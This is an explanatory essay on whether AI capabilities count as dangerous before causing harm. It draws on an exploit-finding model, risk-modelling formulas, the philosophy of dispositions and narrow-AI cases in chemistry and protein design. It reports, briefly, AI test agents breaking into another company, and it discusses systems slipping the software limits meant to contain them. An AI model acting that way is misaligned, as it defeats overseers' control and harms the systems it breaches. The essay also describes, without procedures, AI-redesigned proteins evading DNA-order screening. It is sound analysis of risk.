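# Whether an AI capability can count as dangerous before it has caused large-scale damage

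## What does it mean to call a technology dangerous before it has done great damage?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI), legislators and researchers describe certain abilities of AI systems as dangerous, such as skill at breaking into computers or knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. They often do so before the ability has caused any large-scale damage. Critics answer that a system should be called dangerous only after it has done damage, or that the danger lies in what people do with it. The disagreement is partly about facts, but it also arises because people use a few ordinary words in different senses. A recent model shows where those senses differ.

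In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model, which is a system trained on vast amounts of text, that can also write and run computer code. The trade news site Help Net Security, in *Anthropic* (2026), described the model as able to find zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker) on its own and to write exploits (code that uses a flaw to break into a system). Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair critical software before attackers had a comparable tool. In its May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that more than ten thousand serious flaws had been found. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser.

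Security flaws have been fixed far more slowly than they have been found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. By November, Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings. Its public ledger held 5,276 that Garrity counted as valid and distinct, and only 217 of those were marked "fixed". The ledger evidently leaves out fixes that partners make to their own products, since Mozilla alone reported more than 217 fixes. Garrity also found that attackers were exploiting almost none of the flaws.

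Someone who calls this model dangerous might mean that it can break into important systems, that a break-in is likely, that break-ins are happening, or that Anthropic is right to keep it from the public, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

### Capability, hazard, exposure, risk and harm

A capability is what a system can do when someone tries to make it do so, whether or not it ever does in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that a capability includes how competently the system performs a task and under which conditions. For example, the model Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use to encrypt their connections. It then built an exploit that an attacker could use to forge security certificates and host a convincing copy of a bank's website.

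Propensity is what a system tends to do unprompted or in ordinary use. Anthropic had set Mythos Preview to look for flaws, so the wolfSSL exploit is not evidence that the model would attack anyone unprompted. A model with a harmless propensity could still be dangerous, because an obedient model can write an exploit for a criminal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) asks researchers to assess both "capabilities and propensities" in systems that might undermine human control.

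A hazard is a thing or property able to cause harm. Safety engineers use a similar definition. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that a model is safe, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes model capabilities as hazards because they are dual-use, meaning they serve both good and bad ends. Bengio and colleagues define a hazard as an event or activity, so under their definition the hazard would be the attack, not the ability to mount one. This difference in wording reflects a larger dispute over whether a capability can itself be dangerous.

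Exposure is the extent to which people or systems are within reach of a hazard. Had Anthropic kept Mythos Preview on a computer with no outside connection and no users, the hazard would still have existed, but nobody would have been exposed to it. The company instead allowed limited access and then widened it, so more people could reach the same capability. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 150 more organisations were to join in June, subject to security conditions. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) distinguishes exposure from vulnerability, meaning whatever makes an exposed person or thing easy to damage. Two banks may both be within an attacker's reach, but one that has left its software unpatched is more vulnerable.

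Risk is the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, given the hazard, the exposure and the defences in place. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) traces this definition to an international standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51. The paper also presents an older formulation by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, which requires a statement of risk to give a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. The older formulation is stricter because a number alone cannot satisfy it.

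Harm is damage that has occurred to people, property or institutions. Users of the wolfSSL library were at risk until its maintainers repaired the flaw in it, whether or not an attacker ever found it.

Marginal risk is the risk an AI system adds beyond what existing technologies already allow. The term matters when someone objects that a system offers nothing new. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the project "a fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right, the model is just as capable, but its marginal risk is smaller because attackers could use something else. On the other side, Anthropic cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the Institute's simulated multistep attacks. Both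 claims can be true, because Schneier is talking about finding flaws and the Institute tested carrying an attack through to the end. Anthropic concedes that publicly available models already find large numbers of flaws, but says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are less effective at exploiting flaws.

### From capability to damage

A capability causes large-scale damage only after someone or something acts on it, the attempt succeeds, defences fail, and the losses spread. A threat model describes such a chain of events, including who acts, how and against what. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that risk assessment has to describe these chains, because measures of capability alone do not show how harm comes about.

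To use the wolfSSL flaw for bank fraud, for example, a criminal group would need access to a model that could find the flaw, and a reason to use it. The forged certificate would have to work against real devices as well as in Anthropic's demonstration. The bank's other protections, such as a second login step or a check on unusual transfers, would have to miss the fraud. To cause very large losses, the group would have to repeat the fraud across many customers or banks before the maintainers issued a patch and users installed it.

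Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, turn a chain of this kind into arithmetic. They estimate how many actors attempt a type of attack, how often each tries in a year, how probable it is that every necessary step succeeds, and how much damage a success does. In simplified form:

expected yearly loss = actors × attempts per actor × probability that all steps succeed × damage per success

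Suppose, for illustration, that 100 groups each attempt ten thefts a year. They find a usable flaw in 20% of attempts, get past the target's defences in 10% of those cases, and then escape with the money half the time. One attempt in a hundred succeeds, which makes ten thefts a year. At $2 million each, the expected annual loss is $20 million. If an AI model raises the groups' chance of finding a flaw from 20% to 80%, the expected loss rises to $80 million. If faster patching then cuts their chance of getting past the defences from 10% to 2.5%, the expected loss falls back to $20 million, even though the model is as capable as before.

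Murray and colleagues call capabilities "only the source of risk" for this reason. They also quote a shorter formula from Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, in which the probability of a harmful scenario is the probability that the capability exists, times the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, times the probability that harm follows if someone does. Once testers have demonstrated a capability, the first probability is one, and only the other two are left to estimate. Real cases are harder to estimate than the invented example because the steps depend on one another. A group skilled enough to find an obscure flaw is probably also better than average at evading defences, so an analyst who multiplies average success rates as if they were independent can get the risk badly wrong.

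Each link can be strong or weak independently of the others. With Mythos Preview, limited access weakens the link between the capability and anyone who would abuse it. The defences look weaker. Anthropic reported in May that software maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws it had disclosed to them, though most of the customary 90-day repair period still lay ahead. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow its disclosures because they could not keep up. The links can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic expects other companies to build equally capable models soon, and if one releases such a model without safeguards, far more people will be able to abuse the capability.

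### Danger, present harm and prevention

Arguments about AI tend to conflate three claims: that a system is dangerous, that it is doing harm now, and that it warrants preventive measures.

Calling Mythos Preview dangerous means that it is a hazard and that there is a credible path from it to serious harm. Tests of what the model can do support this claim, together with an account of who could misuse it and what obstacles they would face. The claim doesn't require anyone to have been harmed already. Claiming that the risk is high requires more evidence than claiming only that the path exists.

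Someone who says that a model is doing harm now needs to point to actual losses and give a reason to attribute them to the model. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, calls actual harms "AI incidents" and potential dangers "AI hazards" in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*.

Defenders of a preventive measure have to weigh the risk it would remove against its drawbacks, including the benefits people would lose. By keeping Mythos Preview from the public, for example, Anthropic keeps it from criminals but also from every honest programmer outside the project. Past harm is relevant to this comparison, but other evidence counts too. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that evidence-based policymaking includes prediction, modelling and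 adversarial testing as well as observed harms. Their position does not settle how good a prediction has to be to justify a preventive measure.

A technology can be dangerous before it does harm, and it can do harm without justifying a preventive measure. By Anthropic's account, Mythos Preview was dangerous in May 2026 because of harm it could do but was not doing. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic through the project. Poireault reports that Stenberg examined 34 of them and found that 19 described no vulnerability, while six described real but low-severity ones. The wasted hours harmed a volunteer project, but a ban on such reports would also have stopped the six real ones, and this harm is unrelated to the model's ability to break into a bank.

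Preventive measures, such as an inexpensive test before release, can make sense before anyone knows whether a system is dangerous. A particular restriction can also achieve nothing even when the system is dangerous. If Schneier is right that other models can do the same work, restricting access to this one would barely hinder attackers.

Writers on AI often fail to separate claims about present harm from claims about danger. The news site Transformer argues in *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* that an expert with bad intentions could use a model that is strong only in biology to develop a new biological weapon. It also cites translators who have lost work and suicides in which a flattering chatbot may have played a part. Those are claims about present harm, and they lend little support to the claim about weapons, which rests on a different capability and a different chain of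 events. Critics confuse the two just as often when they answer a claim about danger by pointing out that no catastrophe has happened, without showing what that implies about danger.

Anthropic's case for withholding the model does not rest on any harm the model is already causing. The company says that no developer has safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse that could cause "severe harm". This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but Anthropic sells AI models and benefits from a reputation for building powerful ones, which is a reason to give outside tests more weight than the company's own description.

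### How much damage counts as large-scale

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a September 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, offers a usable threshold for large-scale damage. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the text, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident".

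The figures are more useful for this purpose than the whole definition, which also sets conditions on what the model did. A cyberattack, for instance, qualifies only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a gang used a model to steal $2 billion and directed it at every step, the theft would exceed the damage figure but still seem to fall outside the legal definition.

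The definition also covers only general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many kinds of task, such as Mythos Preview. It excludes narrow AI, which is built for one task or domain, such as protein design, credit scoring or content ranking. The same figures for deaths and dollars can measure the damage from either kind.

Any threshold for a single incident leaves out harm that accumulates in small amounts. In the invented example above, the AI-assisted groups commit forty thefts a year of $2 million each. If they committed 2,500, the total would be $5 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold. An earlier draft of the bill might have covered such a series. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the draft required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries but counted damage from "a single incident, scheme, or course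 of conduct". The legislature lowered the required number of casualties and removed "scheme, or course of conduct".

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested criteria for reporting AI incidents against ten cases and found this gap in practice. In one case, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexual images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Gomez and colleagues judge that a single image might rate two or three on a five-point severity scale, and the whole pattern four or five. SB 53 has no provision for adding the images up, whereas European financial rules require banks to combine related computer failures that share a root cause and assess them as one.

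Other harms do not occur as separate incidents that can be added up. Gomez and colleagues call them standing conditions and cite an OpenAI figure that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. The figure does not measure how many of them ChatGPT made worse, and some would have been ill without it. But even if it harmed many, the damage would have no specific date, and distress and dependence are hard to express in deaths, serious injuries or dollars.

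## Is the danger in the capability or in how it is used?

Anyone who calls Mythos Preview dangerous means that it could do damage, but people disagree about where the danger lies. Some treat it as a property of the model's capabilities, as fragility is a property of glass. Others hold that a capability is harmful only in a particular setting, so the danger depends on who uses it, for what purpose and against which defences. The first group tends to favour restricting or retraining the model, while the second would rather improve email filters and software patching.

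### A glass is fragile before it breaks

Philosophers call fragility a disposition, a property that concerns what a thing would do under certain conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), nothing about an object's actual behaviour ever seems necessary for it to have a disposition. A glass that never leaves its cupboard is fragile, and arsenic in a sealed jar is poisonous. If danger is a disposition to cause harm, a system can be dangerous without having harmed anyone, and people who require damage first have misunderstood the word.

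The philosopher David Lewis analysed words such as "poisonous" by first stating a trigger and a result: someone swallows the substance and dies. A claim that an AI model is dangerous also needs to specify both. The claim might be about capability, that the model would produce a working exploit if a criminal asked for one, or about propensity, that it would attack other computers if a company left it running unsupervised.

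A glass wrapped in packing material would survive a blow, yet it still seems fragile. This is the usual counterexample to the intuitive view that a thing is disposed to break when struck if, and only if, it would break if someone struck it. The philosopher Mark Johnston calls the packing a "masker", because it blocks the breaking without changing the glass. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen instead hold that the wrapped glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing.

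Safeguards on AI models raise the same problem. Suppose a company puts a filter between a model and its users, and the filter blocks every request for an exploit. On Johnston's account, the model is still dangerous and the filter masks the danger, while on Choi and Gundersen's, the filtered product isn't dangerous, though the model would be without its filter. All three would agree about what happens if someone steals the model and runs it unfiltered, so a company can decide how well to guard its model without settling the philosophical question.

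Damage does not prove that a capability is dangerous. Lewis imagined a foam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man nearby who hates the sound so much that he tears the dish apart. Striking the dish results in its breaking, but the dish is not fragile. Similarly, if a driver crashes while reading a chatbot's accurate weather forecast, the harm follows from using the chatbot, but that does not make weather forecasting a dangerous capability. Lewis's answer was that a dish is fragile only if striking it would break it through a direct and standard process. For AI, this means that even after an accident, someone has to show how the capability led to the harm.

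Philosophers also dispute whether a disposition depends only on the thing that has it. Lewis thought it does, and that two exact duplicates under the same laws of nature must have the same dispositions. But in an example from Sydney Shoemaker, a key loses its power to open his front door when a locksmith changes the lock, although the key itself has not changed. Lewis's defenders can reply that the key only ever had the power to open locks of a certain type, and that it still has that power.

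Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that this reply fails and that some dispositions do depend on surroundings. Her examples include weight, visibility and vulnerability. A computer with a known flaw, for instance, stops being vulnerable to outsiders once a separate firewall blocks them, even though the computer itself hasn't changed. Seungbae Park disputes McKitrick's definition and her examples, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports her view. If she is right, someone can treat danger as a disposition and still accept that a change in the surroundings can create or remove it.

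### The case for context

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known version of the contextual view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They argue that whether a capability is harmful depends on context, which the model often lacks. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files.

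Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an attacker who uses AI to search social media for employees of a large company who have posted a lot of personal information. The AI then writes each of them a message that draws on that information. Some employees reply with their login details, which the attacker uses to get into their accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of the AI's tasks is malicious in itself. The tasks become an attack because the attacker's own program combines them, and the model has no access to that program. A model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or for fraud.

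Narayanan and Kapoor had made the point more bluntly in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. They wrote that a phishing email is just a regular email. The malicious part is the linked web page or the attachment, which the attacker doesn't have to show the model. A developer could therefore stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

The example is convincing for the early steps but less so for the last one. Recruiters routinely search public profiles and write personal messages, but few people have an honest reason to log in to a stranger's account with a harvested password. When a model is asked to carry out that step, the request may be some evidence of an attack, although an attacker could still pretend to be testing the company's security with its permission.

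In the 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to biological weapons. They say that information about making pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing the organism and spreading it. Most questions a terrorist would ask are ordinary questions about biology. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the subject agreed. They still think it reasonable for developers to block all nude images, because this inconveniences honest users much less than refusing to write any emails would.

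That concession shows that the argument is largely about the consequences of mistakes. If a capability has few legitimate uses, a developer can block it without knowing the context. Cullen (2024) made a similar reply in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, arguing that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the wider system or the setting in which people use it.

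Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to doubt that a developer can prevent misuse by training a model to recognise bad requests, but they have not shown that the capability is harmless. A capability may be more dangerous if criminals can use it without the developer noticing. They also do not propose waiting for harm. In the 2024 essay, they ask outside testers to find out whether models can automate a whole cyberattack, so that defenders have early warning.

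### The same ability against patched and unpatched software

Suppose two people own identical devices that use wolfSSL, a library in which Mythos Preview found a flaw, and only one of them has installed the patch. An attacker asks the model for an exploit and tries it on both devices. Only the unpatched device accepts the forged security certificate.

The contextual view explains this easily, since only the surroundings differ. Someone who thinks dispositions never depend on surroundings has to reply, as Lewis's defenders do about the key, that the exploit still has the power to defeat any device with this flaw. That is true, but it would be odd to keep calling the exploit dangerous once every owner has installed the repair.

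The danger from a single exploit depends almost wholly on its surroundings, such as whether the flaw it targets has been patched. The danger from a model that can find exploits persists through many such changes. Maintainers patch the flaws they know about, but an attacker can ask the model to search the patched software for another.

A relational account handles both halves of the case by treating danger as a property of a capability together with its surroundings, one that exists before any harm does. Lewis gives a simple example in *Finkish Dispositions*. If he and a certain disc came together, he would have a sensation of yellow. One could say that the disc is disposed to affect him, that he is disposed to respond to it, or that the two form a system disposed to respond when its parts meet. In straightforward cases, he says, it doesn't matter which description we choose. Similarly, one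 could say that the model can break into the unrepaired device, that the device is vulnerable to the model, or that the two together are disposed to produce a break-in. Even a philosopher who rejects McKitrick's argument can accept the last description, because it treats the surroundings as part of the system.

Bommasani and colleagues write that talking about the safety of a knife is different from talking about the safety of a knife on a playground. A knife lying on a playground is dangerous before it has cut anyone, and a parent can pick it up without believing that knives are dangerous everywhere or that shops should stop selling them.

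Surroundings matter more for some capabilities than for others. Bommasani and colleagues also observe that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. A nuclear weapon is dangerous almost anywhere near people, but the ability to write a polite email is dangerous only in very particular circumstances. The ability to find exploits falls between the two.

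This account accepts each side's main point. Danger can exist before harm, as the glass example suggests, and a claim about danger is incomplete until someone describes the surroundings, as Narayanan and Kapoor insist. But the account does not settle which surroundings a developer should consider. A company that supplies a model to one hospital can describe the setting in some detail, while one that lets anyone download a model has to consider every user and every unpatched computer they can reach, and it cannot take the model back. In that case, it is reasonable to call the model dangerous as shorthand for saying that it is dangerous in the world as it is.

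People also disagree about which part of the combination to change. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, argues that in most of the worrying scenarios the trouble comes from the availability of particular capabilities, and the conditions on which they are available, rather than from the model's existence. He suggests that providers could watch for unusual patterns of use, or check the identity of customers who want the most sensitive capabilities, as banks do. Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on defences at the point of attack, such as email scanners and browser warnings. They acknowledge in their 2024 essay that everyone else has to pay for these defences. Although they locate the danger in use, they still hold developers responsible and think they owe society part of that cost, but they know of no legal tool to make developers pay it.

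### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

Attackers already have other tools, so Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to focus on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond that of earlier technologies such as search engines. In the invented example of a hundred criminal groups, the model raised expected annual losses from $20 million to $80 million, so its marginal risk was $60 million a year before any change in the defences.

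Marginal risk can be small when the total risk is large, and vice versa. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor report that they and others compared openly released models with existing tools and defences. They judged the marginal risk low for automatically finding software flaws and substantial for making sexual images of people without their consent. The judgement about software flaws dates from two years before Mythos Preview, so it can't be relied on for current models. Such findings can go out of date within months, because either the models or the tools and defences they are compared with may change.

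Another objection is that if a developer compares each new model with those already on the market, every release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose five successive models each raise criminal groups' expected takings by $12 million a year. A regulator that approves any model adding less than $15 million would approve all five, and annual losses would rise from $20 million to $80 million. Competition makes this worse, because once one company has released a model, a rival with an equally capable one can say that its own adds no danger, and each can use the other's model to excuse its own.

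One answer is for a regulator to compare every model with a fixed baseline, either the tools available in a chosen year or tools that do not use AI. Bommasani and colleagues' comparison with search engines comes close to this, whereas the 2024 essay includes existing AI models in its comparison. With a fixed baseline, the regulator would see the $60 million increase.

Defenders of the moving baseline can reply that if criminals can already download an equally good model, withholding a new one will prevent very little crime, however much damage AI models have done in total. This is a good reply when a company is deciding whether to release one model. It doesn't help a government setting rules for the whole industry, because the government can influence all five releases. It therefore needs to know their combined effect, and how far defences have improved in the meantime.

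### The balance between attack and defence

The same capability often helps both attackers and defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather measure AI risk by the offence-defence balance, which is the advantage one side has over the other in a given field, than by offensive capability alone. They argue that powerful AI often favours defenders, who can search their own systems and repair flaws before attackers find them. Google, for example, added language models to its fuzzing tools, which feed a program unusual inputs to see whether it fails. If developers made their models useless for finding flaws, defenders would lose that help, while determined attackers could train their own models. Stout likewise expects security to depend on spreading defensive AI widely.

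Whether defenders gain the advantage depends on timing as well as skill. Suppose that, without AI, defenders would take 200 days to find a certain flaw and another 90 to get a repair onto people's machines, while attackers would take 300 days to find it. The repair is in place on day 290, ten days before attackers find the flaw. Now suppose that AI makes both sides ten times faster at finding flaws but doesn't speed up repairs. Defenders find the flaw on day 20 and finish repairing it on day 110. Attackers find it on day 30 and have 80 days to exploit it, so defenders are worse off even though AI sped up both sides' searches equally.

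A head start can reverse this. If defenders in the same example get the AI 90 days before attackers do, the attackers find the flaw on day 120, and the defenders are again ten days ahead. This is why Mythos Preview was given to selected organisations first. The plan works only if those organisations use the time to repair flaws. Maintainers had patched only a small share of the reported flaws by May, which suggests that repair is the slow part. The head start also ends when attackers get a comparable model from someone else.

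The balance between attack and defence differs from field to field. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight, but a new vaccine takes months at the least. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore look for ways to stop a biological attack earlier, when someone tries to buy materials for a weapon. They also suggest that AI could help screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences. Such screening would protect people only from attackers who have to order from a supplier that screens.

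### Capability and power

If a model's surroundings can keep a capability harmless, the danger depends largely on whether they will still do so as AI improves. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that they can, because they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. A model that can write exploits but runs on an isolated computer is very capable but has very little power. The same model would have much more power with an internet connection and an administrator's password, because these give it more access and authority.

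Narayanan and Kapoor describe the usual fear about advanced AI as a chain in which growing capability gives AI systems more power, and that power leads to a loss of human control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing, but they want to prevent the increase in power. People who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than any human, tend to doubt that anyone can do this, so they concentrate on giving such a system the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would give each system only the access it needs for its task, monitor what it does, make its actions reversible where possible and build in automatic cut-offs. They expect market forces to encourage this, since businesses have little use for AI that they cannot control. They class a catastrophe caused by an AI with the wrong goals as a "speculative" risk, whose true probability may be zero.

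*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that intelligence has always gone together with power over one's surroundings. Powerful people may not be the cleverest, but they hire clever people, and an AI system could hire both humans and other AIs. Capability and power are still distinct, since plenty of able people have little power, but the objection casts doubt on the assumption that people can keep an AI system's power constant while its capability grows.

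That assumption is especially doubtful for a system that can find exploits. Software enforces most of the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, so such a system may be able to get around them. It may need little else to turn its capability into power. The distinction between capability and power holds up better for a model that designs proteins, because the model cannot do anything with a design until someone makes the protein in a laboratory.

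In September 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models. They said they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity, though they maintained that many of their distinctive claims had held up. Their mistake about precautions weakens their case more than underestimating the speed of progress does, because they had relied on companies to keep capable systems from gaining power.

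## Do narrow AI systems count as dangerous?

Fears about AI systems gaining power mostly concern systems that can do many kinds of task. A program that only designs proteins cannot persuade an employee to reveal a password or hire someone to run an errand. Some people conclude that narrow AI is an ordinary product, like a microscope or a spreadsheet. They think serious danger would begin only with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do almost everything a person can. Others think a system can be dangerous if it is highly skilled in just one hazardous field.

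### Whether serious danger needs general intelligence

One argument for treating narrow AI tools as ordinary products is that they help with only a small part of what a catastrophe requires. A biological attack, for example, takes many steps between choosing a pathogen and spreading it. A narrow tool helps with one or two, and people have to manage the rest. A generally intelligent system might plan the whole attack and change the plan when something failed. A narrow tool also can't resist the people who run it.

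Transformer conceded in November 2025 that some risks, such as a loss of human control, depend on AGI. But it said a malicious expert with a biology model does not need AGI to be dangerous, since "a toddler with a gun can still be deadly". People who equate catastrophic risk with AGI tend to stop listening because AGI is ill-defined and seems distant.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims made for large language models, reached a similar conclusion about Mythos Preview in April 2026. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he calls the question of whether the model is AGI a red herring, because it could do great damage even if it is unreliable outside coding and mathematics. He also suspects that the model is less alarming than Anthropic made it sound. His examples are all general-purpose models, so they support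 the claim that a dangerous system can be bad at many things, but they are not evidence about systems built for a single task.

Both sides can agree that causing a catastrophe takes many kinds of ability, but they differ over whether the AI has to supply all of them. A trained chemist already has general intelligence and needs help only with what she can't do herself. A narrow tool is therefore dangerous to the extent that it does a step that would otherwise have stopped her. For example, a tool for designing weapons adds a lot of danger if design is the hard part, but little if the hard part is making and spreading the weapon.

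### Toxic molecules from drug-discovery software

In 2020 the organisers of a conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a US company that looks for treatments for rare diseases, to speak about how people might misuse software like its own. The company's program, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and normally uses toxicity data to avoid harmful ones. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* describes how Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, then used it to look for toxic molecules resembling the nerve agent VX instead.

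MegaSyn produced 40,000 candidate molecules in under six hours on a 2015 Mac. They included VX, other known chemical weapons and many new molecules, some of which the program predicted would be more toxic than VX. Urbina, Ekins and colleagues published the result in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the work involved no general-purpose AI.

The new molecules were only predicted to be toxic. Urbina and Ekins chose not to narrow down the list, and they did not make or test any of the substances. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, objected that in such programmes, what seemed possible in theory has repeatedly failed in practice. She also thought it could be premature to restrict the software, as Urbina and his colleagues had proposed, before anyone had shown that it would readily help produce a weapon.

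Another reason for doubt is that the system may add little to the existing risk. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) complains of an "unreasonable spectre", given how many chemical agents already exist. An attacker who can make a nerve agent could make a known one. A new molecule would help only if it had some advantage over known agents, and the demonstration did not test for any such advantage.

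*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a recent review of cancer drug research, argues more narrowly that the hazard lies in how easily someone can turn a drug-design program towards poisons, whether or not the particular molecules are toxic. That seems only half right, because the ease of producing new designs would hardly matter if none of them worked. The known weapons on the list suggest that the program was finding real poisons, but nobody needs the program to find those. Although the demonstration is good evidence that drug-design software is dual-use, it is weak evidence that the software makes a chemical attack more likely.

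### Disguised proteins and the screening of DNA orders

A later study tested a narrow AI tool against the screening software that many DNA suppliers use. Laboratories commonly buy made-to-order DNA, which carries the instructions for making a protein, from these suppliers. The software compares each order with known proteins of concern, such as toxins. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening for genes*, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University explains that the software relies largely on resemblance. A protein that does the same job but has a very different sequence might therefore get through.

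In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used openly available design software to change the sequences of dangerous proteins in roughly this way. Thousands of the variants passed the screening. The group, which included Microsoft researchers and people from the screening industry, then wrote and installed patches for the screening tools. An earlier account of the project, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reports an average detection rate of 97% across the tools after patching. That figure covers only the variants that were computationally predicted to be more likely to work like the original proteins.

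Nobody had made the variants, so the earlier study could not show that they would be harmful. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) made redesigned versions of harmless stand-in proteins in the laboratory and measured whether they still worked. Some designs had a predicted structure close to the original's but did not keep its activity. They concluded that the tools were "not yet powerful enough" to rewrite a given protein reliably so that it both worked and escaped screening, and found that testing the designs took considerable time, skill and money.

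An attacker needs a protein that is disguised and still works. The first study showed that the software could disguise a sequence, while the second, a laboratory study, cast doubt on whether a disguised protein would still work. Several people, including Bruce Wittmann, worked on both studies, so the doubt comes partly from researchers who had raised the alarm. However, a preprint of the second study limits its conclusion to design tools in common use in early 2024, and more than two years of development have followed.

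The repair also changed the danger, although the design software stayed the same. If a buyer ordered 1,000 of the more plausible variants, a screen that caught 97% would miss about 30, but it would flag the other 970, and the buyer would not know which of the 30 worked. Daniel McCluskey of the University of Hertfordshire told the Science Media Centre that the finding was "something to be aware of, but not to be alarmed about". Krasnogor was more worried and wanted action before further advances make it cheaper to produce and test such proteins.

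### How many biological tools could help an attacker

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that rated 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools as having high misuse potential. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, so anyone could download and alter them.

These percentages come from small numbers. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, describes how researchers found 1,131 tools in eight categories, including protein engineering and vaccine design, and chose 57 of the most advanced to assess. They rated 13 of the 57 "Red" and 15 "Amber", according to *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, a page by RAND, which did the work with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The 23% is therefore 13 tools, and the 61.5% is eight of those 13. Because the researchers picked the 57 for being advanced, the 23% is not an estimate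 for biological software in general.

The ratings combine a tool's capabilities with its maturity and availability, so they mix hazard with exposure. A modest tool that anyone can download may get a worse rating than a more capable one that its owner keeps private. Zakaria presents the index as a way to choose which tools to examine more closely. A Red rating is thus a reason to test a tool, but it falls well short of showing that someone could cause mass casualties with it. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, found that biological AI models had only a limited ability to predict how pathogens cause disease.

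### Damage by systems with no hazardous skill

The biological tools are worrying because of what they might help someone do, but the best-known damage done by narrow systems came from software with ordinary abilities.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to be wrong, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand but could not see why they had scored highly. Over several years the authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and it often demanded back a whole year's benefit over a small mistake. Many families fell deep into debt, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

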